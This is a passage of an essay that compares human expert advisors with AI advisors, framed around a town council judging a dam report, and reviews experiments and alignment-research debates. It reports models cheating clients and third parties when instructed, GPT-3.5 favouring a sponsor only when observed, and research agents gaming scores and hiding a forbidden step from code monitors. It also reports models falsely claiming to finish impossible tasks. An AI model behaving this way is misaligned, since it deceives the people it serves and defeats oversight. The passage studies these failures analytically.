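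The objection is strongest against claims about hidden aims. Marks and colleagues deliberately created the hidden aim they studied, and Apollo Research staged its tasks, so neither study shows that a model in everyday use works towards a private goal. GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of misreporting and of exceeding instructions, neither of which requires a private goal. An advisor that believed in nothing and only played parts could still do damage if it had access to real tools, and the client would need protection from it. But the client could not infer that the advisor would behave like a person with something to gain, for example by waiting for a better opportunity.

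Much of the evidence about human experts is also staged. The Athenian taxi passengers were research assistants, and the Swiss dental patient had nothing wrong with his teeth, but the drivers and dentists did not know this. In at least 23 of the answers that Finke and Casper collected, however, two Claude models wrote that the user might be testing them, for example to see whether they would believe a fabricated article about Anthropic. A model that suspects a test may behave badly because the scenario seems to call for it, or may behave better than usual, so the measured rates could be too high or too low. Researchers could reduce the problem by building their tests from real users' questions, as Finke and Casper suggest.

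## Experiments that put people and AI systems in the same role

The flight and book experiments did not compare chatbots with human sellers, but a few studies have given people and language models the same task and the same temptation. Most use simple games with small payoffs, and newer models have replaced many of those tested. Still, these studies are the most direct evidence on whether an AI advisor behaves differently from Hale.

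### Asking someone else to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran thirteen experiments on delegating a task in which lying pays. In most of them, participants saw ten die rolls in private and, for each roll, earned the number they reported in cents. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

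| How participants reported their rolls | Approximate share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| Through a machine, with an exact rule for each roll | 75% |
| Through a machine, by choosing the examples it learned from | 50% |
| Through a machine, by setting a dial between accuracy and profit | 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave much the same results. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid profitable lies partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. People have to spell out the lie if they tell a machine to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 2, but not if they turn a dial towards profit.

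These two experiments had no human assistant with a dial, although clients can give people vague goals too. Köbis and colleagues compared human and machine assistants directly by asking 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no reliable difference between the two. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, people wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their earnings and human assistants 85.0%. So the form of the instruction seems to matter much more than who receives it. For example, a mayor who would never ask anyone to falsify a seepage reading might still ask for "the strongest case for keeping the old dam".

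### Who carries out the request

Human and machine assistants both nearly always complied with requests for honest reports, but they responded very differently to instructions to cheat as much as possible. Köbis and colleagues found that people followed those instructions only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. In the die game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. The models complied less often when the task involved tax, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong, but they still complied with about 60% of the requests.

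The wording of the instructions does not explain the gap. When the researchers swapped the human and AI assistants' instructions without telling them, the AI systems still cheated and many of the people still refused.

Köbis and colleagues then tried to make the models refuse by adding a general reminder about fairness, a statement that misreporting the die is dishonest, or a flat prohibition. They put each message either in the system prompt or at the end of the client's request. The flat prohibition worked best, especially at the end of the request. This is hard to apply in practice, because somebody would have to anticipate each kind of cheating, and a client who wants to cheat won't add the prohibition himself. GPT-4 was the oldest of the four models and the easiest to restrain, so newer models do not necessarily refuse more often. But all four date from 2023 or 2024, and current models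 may behave differently.

These results are partly good news for clients, because the assistants that cheated were doing what their clients asked, at the expense of the experimenters or, in the tax game, the Red Cross. Under a standard agency model, the person who refused would be the disloyal agent. Some participants apparently agreed. When they could choose an assistant based on its past reports, they preferred dishonest ones, and they were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Reputation can therefore reward the wrong behaviour, as it does for the expert witness whom defence lawyers keep hiring.

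### Bad advice from either source

AI systems can also encourage cheating by giving advice. In another die-rolling experiment, reported in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), people who received no advice reported an average roll of 4.22, while those who read AI-generated advice encouraging dishonesty reported 4.99. A fair die averages 3.5, so the advice roughly doubled the average exaggeration, from 0.72 to 1.49. AI-generated advice to be honest had no effect.

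Human and AI advice had much the same influence when readers did not know which they were reading, and telling them that a text came from an AI did not significantly weaken its effect. The model was GPT-2, which is primitive by current standards. A later version of the study, *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), told participants that its model had learned from advice written by other people in the study. A model that imitates human advice might be expected to have the same effect, so the similarity is weak evidence about systems that compose their own arguments. The labelling result does suggest that marking advice as AI-written would not protect people from being persuaded to act dishonestly.

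### Experts who can cheat their clients

Hale's council is more worried about an expert who cheats the client. Erlei (2025) tested this in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* with a credence goods game. Each client is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one and cannot tell which. A cure is worth 10. The full treatment costs the expert 6 and cures either problem, while the minor treatment costs 2 and cures only the small one. Experts post a price for each treatment, and clients either choose an expert to visit or stay away and keep 1.6.

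Suppose an expert charges 3 for the minor treatment and 7 for the full one. Honest work earns the expert 1 per client either way. An expert who gives every client the minor treatment and charges 7 earns 5 per client, and a client with a big problem pays 7 for a treatment that doesn't fix it.

About 300 Americans played the expert. Only 15% to 20% chose to overcharge, although about 30% planned to cheat at least one of their four clients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated whenever it could, both when Erlei told it to maximise the expert's earnings and when he gave it no objective. It was mostly honest when he told it to care only about fairness or about the expert and client's combined earnings.

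The model followed these instructions literally. In one version of the game, a liability rule required experts to cure the client but let them charge either price. When instructed to maximise combined earnings, the model overcharged 92% of the time, since overcharging moves money from the client to the expert without changing the total.

These results depend on what counts as normal human behaviour. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the game with GPT-5.1 over sixteen rounds and compared it with the people in Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's (2011) laboratory game. The table shows how often experts cheated when clients couldn't identify them from one round to the next or see which treatment they had given.

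| Expert | Gave too little treatment | Charged for more than it did |
|---|---|---|
| People (2011) | 73% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated objective | nearly 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1, maximising its own earnings | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, caring only about fairness | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1, maximising combined earnings | 6% | 7% |

People cheated far more in the 2011 laboratory experiment than in Erlei's. This may be because the laboratory game lasted longer, which gave players time to grow cynical, or because Erlei excluded the roughly 60% of would-be participants who failed a test of the rules. The conclusion that people are more honest than AI is safe for Erlei's sample but much weaker for the 2011 data.

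The clearer difference is in how much experts vary. Some people cheat and some don't, whatever the incentives, so a town that hires an engineer could get either kind. Changing one sentence in GPT-5.1's instructions took it from almost always giving too little treatment to almost never doing so. The advice a town gets from an AI system therefore depends heavily on a sentence the town usually can't see.

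Safeguards also had less predictable effects in the AI markets. When clients could see which treatment they had received, the share of possible gains achieved rose from 13% to 34% in the 2011 market, but fell from 47% to 9% with GPT-5.1 and no stated objective. Letting clients recognise individual experts raised their total earnings from $103 to $184 when the experts had no stated objective, but cut them from $160 to $55 when the experts were selfish.

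GPT-5.1 played the clients as well as the experts, so this result reflects how both behaved. The AI clients chose experts with low prices and did not consider whether those prices gave the expert a reason to cheat. Reputation can't keep an expert honest if clients keep coming back after he has cheated them. A human council might have done better.

### Publishing the advisor's instructions

In another of Erlei's experiments, human experts could hand their decisions to Claude and choose its objective. Most delegated, and a small majority of those experts chose an objective that took the client's earnings into account.

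When clients could not see the objective of an expert's AI, 53% picked an expert with a selfish AI, which tended to charge less. When they could see it, 11% did, and the share who picked an expert whose AI maximised combined earnings rose from 20% to 58%. The market achieved 74% of the possible gains when the objectives were visible, 52% when they were secret, and 61% when all the experts were human.

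An AI advisor's instructions are a text that the company could publish and an inspector could compare with what the system receives. This would give the council a new safeguard, since human experts have nothing quite like it. Moreno can promise to put the town first, but the council cannot read her motives and has to infer them from her behaviour.

Publishing a model's instructions would work only as well as the model follows them. Many of the models that Wu and colleagues told to consider only the customer's interests still recommended the sponsored flight, and training can give a model tendencies that aren't in its instructions. The clients in Erlei's experiment could rely on the published objective because the game was so simple that the objective largely determined how the AI treated them.

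### An agent with two masters

In an early experiment reported in *Of Models and Tin Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conflicting loyalties. They told the models to act in a shopper's best interests and also to represent Shell, whose profits the models were supposed to care about deeply. The shopper had $50,000 and preferred an electric car for environmental reasons. The shop offered a Tesla for $40,000 and a petrol Porsche for $50,000.

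GPT-4 bought the Porsche in nearly every trial. GPT-3.5's choice depended on who would read its explanation. It bought the Porsche between 62% and 77% of the time when Shell would see the explanation, and almost always bought the Tesla when Shell would not. The weaker model looked more human here, because its behaviour resembled that of an employee who favours the company only when the manager is listening.

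In the other half of the 960 trials, a customer wanted to rent a Nazi propaganda film but would settle for a romantic comedy. The models represented OpenAI and its ethical guidelines, and they chose the comedy every time.

The study had no human shop assistants for comparison, and its prompt described Shell's values at much greater length than the shopper's wishes. It is now mainly of historical interest. Wu and colleagues' flight experiments test the same conflict on newer models, with less heavy-handed instructions.

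The models in all these games mostly served whoever had written the most forceful instructions. They cheated third parties on behalf of their clients in Köbis and colleagues' experiments, cheated clients on behalf of the expert in Erlei's, and cheated the shopper on behalf of Shell. People did all of this too, but less consistently.

### How clients respond

Older experiments found both *algorithm aversion*, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and *algorithm appreciation*, in which people give advice more weight because they think it came from an algorithm. Newer evidence suggests that neither is a general rule. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a recurrent "machine penalty", in which people often cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial. In the die-rolling study, however, warning people that advice came from an AI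 did little to reduce its influence.

Erlei's results suggest that the penalty for AI depends on how exposed people feel. Without safeguards, 66% of clients were willing to visit a human expert, but only 44% to 50% were willing to visit an AI. When the liability rule guaranteed a cure, about 78% visited, whether the expert was human or AI. The caution was sensible, since the AI experts did cheat unprotected clients. The result is encouraging for courts that hold companies responsible for their chatbots, although no real malpractice law comes close to guaranteeing a cure.

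People can also be wrong to mistrust AI agents. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) studied a game in which a group must contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. People who delegated their contributions to artificial agents cooperated more, the opposite of delegation's effect in the die game. In a version that mixed people with agents, 12 of 15 people from groups that failed believed that the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

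Many clients will meet AI through a human advisor who uses it. In *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Draper and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play students choosing courses with an academic advisor. In some versions the advisor overlooked an invalid course. Either the advisor then found the mistake in a rule book, or an AI assistant caught it, automatically or when the advisor asked for a check. Every student ended up with a valid timetable.

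Students who saw a mistake rated the advisor as less expert, less honest and less well-meaning, and were less willing to use the advisor again. They gave the AI no significant extra credit for catching the mistake, and whether the advisor had asked for the check made no significant difference. An earlier analysis of 77 people gave weak evidence that asking the AI makes an advisor look less competent, but the larger sample did not confirm this. The study could have missed small effects, the stakes were low, and the AI was always right when it intervened.

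If engineers' clients react the same way, Hale has a reason to hide his AI system's corrections. The council would think less of him for a mistake his checking had caught, even though an engineer whose software catches his mistakes is safer than one who makes the same mistakes without software and doesn't notice them.

### The colleague who refuses

The best candidate in these experiments for a difference in kind is that replacing a person with an AI system removes someone who might refuse a dishonest request. This matters even to a client who would never make such a request, because the advisor's own staff may have to decide whether to deceive that client.

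Suppose the director of Hale's firm wants the report to recommend rebuilding whatever the measurements show. He needs the cooperation of a driller, a laboratory technician, the engineer who runs the seepage calculation, a reviewer, and Hale, who signs. If each would go along with a probability of one in three, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is

(1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.4%.

If AI agents did all five jobs, and each complied 95% of the time, the chance that all five would comply would be 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%. The council has never had to think about this protection, because any firm that needed several people to do the work already had it.

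These figures probably exaggerate the difference. Employees influence one another and have salaries and careers to lose, whereas the people who refused in Köbis and colleagues' experiments gave up only a small payment. The records of American financial advisers show that colleagues do not always stop misconduct. Still, a single refusal can be enough to stop it, because a technician who refuses to change a result knows that somebody asked and can tell the council. When an AI system refuses, the director can reword the request, start a new conversation or try another model, and often nobody else will know.

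Refusal is a matter of degree, because it is weaker in the AI models rather than absent. Llama 3.3 refused about a fifth of the requests for full cheating in the die game. All the models refused more often when the task involved tax, and more often still when given a firm prohibition. Developers could train models to refuse to falsify measurements, much as they already train them to refuse other harmful requests.

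But the director can control software in a way he can't control staff. He can bribe or threaten a technician, but he can't directly change what she believes is right, and he has to deal with each employee separately. A firm that runs its own copy of a downloadable model can retrain it until it no longer refuses, and every copy will then comply. That firm no longer has a technician who might refuse independently, and paying or supervising the AI agents more would not replace her. If the firm rents a model from an outside developer, the developer's restrictions may block some of the requests she would have refused, but one company's policy then replaces the separate judgements of many people.

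Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may create more of a record than delegating to people, and a written instruction to ignore the blocked drain is easier to prove than a spoken one. But the firm holds that record, and a court won't order the firm to hand it over unless someone already suspects the firm. Before it accepts the report, the council could ask who took the measurements and ran the calculation, and talk to those people without the director in the room.

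## Whether a client can check work he could not do himself

A technician could tell the council that someone had altered her measurements, but she might not be able to tell it whether the measurements mean the dam needs rebuilding. To judge that, the council would have to check an analysis that none of its members could have done. On one view, this lack of expertise is the main limit on what anyone can delegate, and whether the advisor is a person or an AI system matters much less.

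### Seven red lines

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth opens *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023) with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

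Wentworth thinks that buying intellectual work you couldn't do yourself usually goes like this, and that the trouble starts with the request, because a client who doesn't know what is possible may ask for the wrong thing. For example, the council might demand a dam that lets no water through, although every earth dam seeps a little. A well-meaning engineer might ignore the demand and do what he thinks the town needs, but he could easily misjudge its priorities.

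The client also has to choose the expert. Like Plato, Wentworth holds that recognising expertise takes some expertise. He quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who thought American cars were ugly because executives with bad taste cannot tell which designers are good. Developers face the same difficulty when they decide which behaviour to reward in an AI system.

Even a good choice of expert doesn't ensure that the client will understand the answer. Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of the plan it has just proposed. The model produces whatever text would normally follow such a question. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds no sign of deception, so their boss decides to trust the answer. The model hasn't lied, but it hasn't assessed the plan either. (Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler than this one.)

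Finally, a client who can't tell that the work has failed can't correct it by trial and error, which is how people fix most ordinary mistakes.

Wentworth was arguing against the proposal that people should have AI systems solve the alignment problem for them. Most versions of this proposal try to make the AI a better or more honest expert, which he thought would do little about the client's ignorance. Better interfaces might help. He recalled an aircraft whose pilots kept retracting the wheels as they came in to land, because the wheel lever was identical to the flap lever beside it. Designers fixed this by putting a small rubber wheel on the wheel lever, but they could only do this because they knew which mistake to prevent. He therefore mainly advised people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves, and he expected even partial knowledge to help.

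This argument applies to human experts as well as AIs. If it is right, the council has the same problem with Hale, so there is no difference in kind. The council would then have little reason to trust either kind of advice.

### Recognising good work and producing it

Jonathan Paulson, one of Wentworth's readers, objected that the argument would also apply to ordinary delegation, which often works. Most white-collar work is delegated, and it is often easier to be confident that a job is done properly than to do it. For example, Apple sells iPhones that work even though no individual could design a whole one.

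Wentworth answered that delegation mostly succeeds for other reasons. Often, he said, the client could have done the work himself or only wants to look good to people who know no better. In other cases the service is fairly standard, so experts such as doctors can tell when a colleague makes mistakes. He guessed that Steve Jobs could have done any single piece of the iPhone's design, and that Boeing, which has nobody like Jobs, makes planes that are "probably wildly suboptimal". He gave no evidence about the planes, and even if he is right, most passengers would count a plane that is far from ideal but hardly ever crashes as successful delegation.

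Another reader, DirectedEvolution, pointed out that some achievements are hard to engineer but easy to recognise. John F. Kennedy could have offered $500 million to any American organisation that landed astronauts on the moon, without knowing how to build a rocket. But Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because nobody then had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked. The council is closer to Louis's position, since ten years can pass without trouble after bad advice about a dam almost as easily as after good advice. DirectedEvolution agreed with Wentworth that AI alignment has no equivalent of watching the astronauts land. Wentworth added that people can verify more as they learn more.

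Simon Fischer joked that Wentworth's claim would prove that P = NP. That conjecture, which most computer scientists think is false, says that a computer can quickly find a solution to any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, for example, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Wentworth replied that the theory deals with precisely stated problems. In practice, clients often don't know whether the problem they have stated is the one they want solved.

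They also disagreed about software. Wentworth's uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to write an app to track his customers, and it was a mess. Fischer said a client doesn't need to be a programmer to notice that an app is slow and full of bugs. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle couldn't tell which developers were competent and didn't have the money to keep hiring them until he found one. AI systems weaken this part of Wentworth's argument, because his uncle could now ask for twenty versions of the app and keep the one that works. Twenty versions of the dam report would not help the council in the same way, because it can't tell which one is right.

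Steven Byrnes raised a different objection, that if people can't recognise a good solution to the alignment problem, they can't solve it on their own either, so the argument is no reason to prefer human research. Wentworth answered that people who want to hand the problem to AI have usually not tried hard to understand it. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, said that this didn't describe him. He thought people should do alignment research now, partly so they could automate it better later. He also thought that if today's researchers could succeed with much more time, they could probably also succeed with the help of many AI systems of roughly human ability.

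Byrnes's objection is strong when a whole field lacks the answer. It doesn't apply to the council, since many engineers can assess dams even though the councillors can't. The council can therefore remedy its ignorance more easily than the alignment researchers can, by consulting one of those engineers. It can use Goldman's tests to choose between them.

### How much of a report anyone can check

Whether work is easier to check than to produce depends on the kind of work. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a precise measurement has improved, such as how well a model predicts text. In "normal science", which includes most of biology and physics, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and they can run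 more experiments to find out. Carlsmith also puts mathematics here because it has well-established ways of checking arguments. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, people can only think about the work and argue about it.

This classification depends on which checks are available, not on how hard the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because people could test its predictions. A question with a factual answer can still be conceptual if the answer comes too late to help anyone judge the work. The dam report contains all three kinds.

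| Question in the report | How someone could check the answer | Carlsmith's category |
|---|---|---|
| How much water will seep through next month? | Read the gauge | Number-go-up |
| Is a blocked drain causing the seepage? | Clear the drain and see whether the flow changes | Normal science |
| How likely is a collapse in the next fifty years? | Examine the reasoning, since the answer comes too late | Mostly conceptual |
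| How much danger should the families below the dam accept? | Argue about it | Conceptual |

An advisor could be right about the gauge and the drain but wrong about whether to rebuild. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating science and a much weaker one with conceptual work, where disagreements can persist indefinitely. He also says mistakes matter more in some fields than in others. If a flaw spoils an attempt to make an AI model more capable, the developers can try again, but they may not get a second chance if the flaw is in the argument that a dangerous model is safe. The town would be in much the same position if the argument that its dam would hold were flawed.

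One of Carlsmith's readers objected that even ordinary science depends on noticing what is missing. People can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper overlooks an important idea, but they can't check its claim that the paper overlooks nothing. Similarly, the council can send someone to look at a blocked drain that the report mentions, but nothing in the report will prompt it to look at a drain that the advisor left out. Checking therefore catches false statements better than omissions, whether the advisor is Hale or an AI system.

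Carlsmith also points out that when people judge a piece of work, they usually consider where it came from as well as its merits. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. People who evaluate a colleague's research usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, and Carlsmith thinks such evidence may be harder to get with AI.

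A long, coherent report with plausible calculations used to be some evidence that a competent engineer had spent weeks on it. A language model can produce one in minutes whether or not the analysis is sound, which puts AI advisors at a disadvantage. The council could read Hale's report and the AI system's report equally carefully and still have less reason to believe the second.

### Proofs that a computer can check

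A client needs the least expertise when a machine can do the checking. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in enough detail for a computer to confirm that each step follows from the ones before. In August 2026, OpenAI published an AI model's solutions to ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean versions of all ten proofs left no step unverified.

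In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts formed 372 groups of related results. Only some came with machine-checked proofs, and OpenAI acknowledged that the others might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof and revised another fourteen, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

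People have to check the rest. If each group has one main result, about 216 of the 372 had no machine-checked proof. At OpenAI's average of about three hours of computing per result, the model could have produced those 216 in 27 days, not counting failed attempts. If each took a specialist a month to check, all 216 would take 18 years of work. The month is a guess, but International Business Times Australia reports that major results typically need months or even years of expert review. OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs, which will shrink the backlog.

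When a client receives a complete Lean proof, the computer can check that it establishes the statement written in Lean, but somebody still has to check that this is the statement the client cares about. Suppose he wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the definition of "prime" accidentally included 9, even a flawless proof would not establish that. Wentworth's reply to Fischer applies here too, although checking a definition is much easier than checking a long proof.

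A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is new or important. An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release described publication as the start of a process. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) says that people still need time to understand the work and fit it into what they already know.

A machine-checked dam report would have a similar gap. Software could confirm that the seepage figures follow from the equations and soil measurements, but not that the equations suit this embankment or that the soil between the boreholes resembles the soil taken from them.

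### Repairs that a test can score

Some research aims to improve a score rather than produce a proof that can be checked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent read existing research, proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about half an hour and received a score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

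The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance the method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 on a test has closed 75% of the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on the third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. So an agent couldn't succeed by improving only on the easiest tests.

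The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues kept a further test secret for each fault. The leading methods beat the untrained model on all ten secret tests, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked to improve the score on a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so the result depended on people choosing a good set of tests.

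Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a proposal. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic, which supported the study. But the researchers had only one attempt, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150, some of which must have scored high partly by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

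The study is good evidence for Paulson's principle, because people could write a test for deception without knowing how to fix it. It is also compatible with Wentworth's advice, because writing and validating the tests took expertise in alignment that a town council would not have.

The agents sometimes pursued the score in ways their clients didn't want. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the tests, or hid a forbidden step from the software that reviewed their code. The true rate may be higher, since the count includes only the cheating that monitoring caught.

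### Questions without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied a task with no numerical score to improve. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed in ways that might make it unreliable. The agent had six days, $3,000 of computing credit and hardware for experiments to write its own paper on each. The original authors then graded the results. Their findings were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answers.

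The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. They started with ideas much like the authors' own but gave up on the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

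Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent the results, and the agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The failures therefore came from a lack of competence and judgement rather than disloyalty, and watching the agents more closely for cheating would not have prevented them.

The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own review process never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the models are better at judging research than at producing it. That would again support Paulson, but both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would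 have seemed just as good a judge.

The study's human judges were close to Wentworth's ideal client, because they had spent months on the same questions. Most reviewers know much less about the work they judge. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process. A client who relies on experts to check an AI system's research should not assume that experts check human research reliably.

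Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. But they described basic faults that are hard to explain as differences in taste, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

Their method also suggests how less expert clients could test an advisor. One of Wentworth's readers had proposed a similar test, giving an AI only what people knew before a famous discovery and seeing whether it reached the same result. Clients could likewise test an advisor on dams that engineers have taken apart, as long as nobody has published the findings.

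### More plausible work than anyone can review

Cheap production can make a reviewer's approval less informative even if she is as good at her job as ever. Suppose that Moreno reviews designs for repairing the dam, and approves 95% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones. If half the designs that engineers send her are sound, then so are 95% of those she approves. Now suppose an AI system sends her 100 designs, of which only one is sound. She will probably approve that one, along with about five of the others. The chance that a design she has approved is sound is then

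0.95 / (0.95 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 16%.

The council can protect itself by asking how many designs the system produced and how many were good. OpenAI published the number of problems its model had attempted, which lets readers see how selective the collection is. But Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and report only the acceptances. A large number of attempts is much less of a problem when a check almost never passes bad work, as with Lean.

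Training can also weaken review. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry about tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train a system on reviewers' approval, it learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers tend to miss.

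Suppose an untrained system makes 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, so they miss 26. Training then eliminates 72 of the obvious mistakes. If reviewers catch each kind at the same rate as before, they miss about 19 of the remaining 28 mistakes. The client is better off, even though reviewers now catch 33% of the mistakes instead of 74%.

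But training might also teach the system to disguise mistakes instead of avoiding them. If half of those 72 obvious mistakes became subtle ones, the system would make 64 mistakes and reviewers would miss about 51. The client would be worse off than before training, but the reviewers would find fewer faults and probably think the system had improved. So a client cannot tell from a rising approval rate whether the advice is getting better.

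Human experts also learn what their reviewers like. An academic who wants to publish avoids the mistakes that referees notice, and a consultant learns which reports his clients accept without questions. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that the pressure to satisfy reviewers is greater for AI-written research. This is a difference of degree, though it may be large, since training can use far more judgements than any consultant receives in a career.

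They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that no person would make, and that reviewers therefore don't look for. For example, an agent writing a test for deceptive behaviour might put the word "scheming" in a filename that the model being tested can see. A human researcher would be unlikely to give the test away like that. Such mistakes may be easy to correct once someone notices them, and reviewers could learn to look for them, as they have learned to check AI-written reports for invented references.

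Wentworth's client might have more trouble with an AI system than with the expert in the sketch, who said that the job was impossible. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. A council that asked an AI system for a dam that never seeps might similarly receive a report falsely claiming to describe one.

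Chen and colleagues' secret tests suggest a partial remedy. They were informative because the agents had no chance to optimise for them. Similarly, a reviewer's approval is better evidence if it played no part in training the system. Moreno has never rated an AI system's answers, so no system has learned what she in particular overlooks. But she learned her profession from the same textbooks as the engineers who did rate answers, so she probably overlooks many of the same things.

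## Whether a second AI gives a second opinion

The council could also show the AI system's report to another AI system. This would take minutes and cost very little, whereas a second opinion from a human engineer takes weeks and costs a fee. But a second opinion is useful only if the new advisor notices what the first one missed or concealed, and AI systems may be too alike for that.

### Why rivals help

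Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied advisors who can leave facts out but can't lie, because the client can verify what they present. Suppose Hale's firm builds dams and Moreno works for a repair contractor. Soil samples show some erosion inside the embankment, which favours rebuilding. A drain is also blocked, which could explain the seepage and so favours a repair. Hale presents the samples and leaves out the drain, while Moreno does the opposite. The council hears about both, even if none of its members would have thought to ask about drains.

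A better-informed client could manage with one advisor. If the council knew that drains matter and that Hale profits from rebuilding, it could treat his silence about the drain as a bad sign. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can substitute for this kind of knowledge if the advisors' interests are opposed enough. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that some advisor must want the client to know the truth, whatever it is. That condition would fail if Hale and Moreno both hoped to build the new dam, because neither would mention the drain.

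Rivals may also work harder. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) helps explain why a client that can tie pay only to its final decision might hire two partisans instead of one neutral investigator. Suppose searches for evidence for and against rebuilding each have a 50% chance of success. If the council gets evidence on both sides or on neither, it compromises with a partial repair. An investigator who earns a bonus for a clear decision has a 50% chance of getting it whether he does one search or both, because evidence on both sides cancels out, so he has no reason to do the second. But if Hale gets a bonus when the council rebuilds and Moreno gets one when it leaves the dam alone, each has a reason to search.

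An AI system has no use for a bonus, but a developer can create a similar incentive by rewarding it for winning arguments during training. Opposed interests don't help with honest mistakes, so the council also needs advisors who make different mistakes. The advisors must also not collude, since Hale and Moreno could agree to keep quiet about the drain and share the contract.

### What shared mistakes do to a majority

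Suppose the council asks three advisors whether the dam needs rebuilding, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

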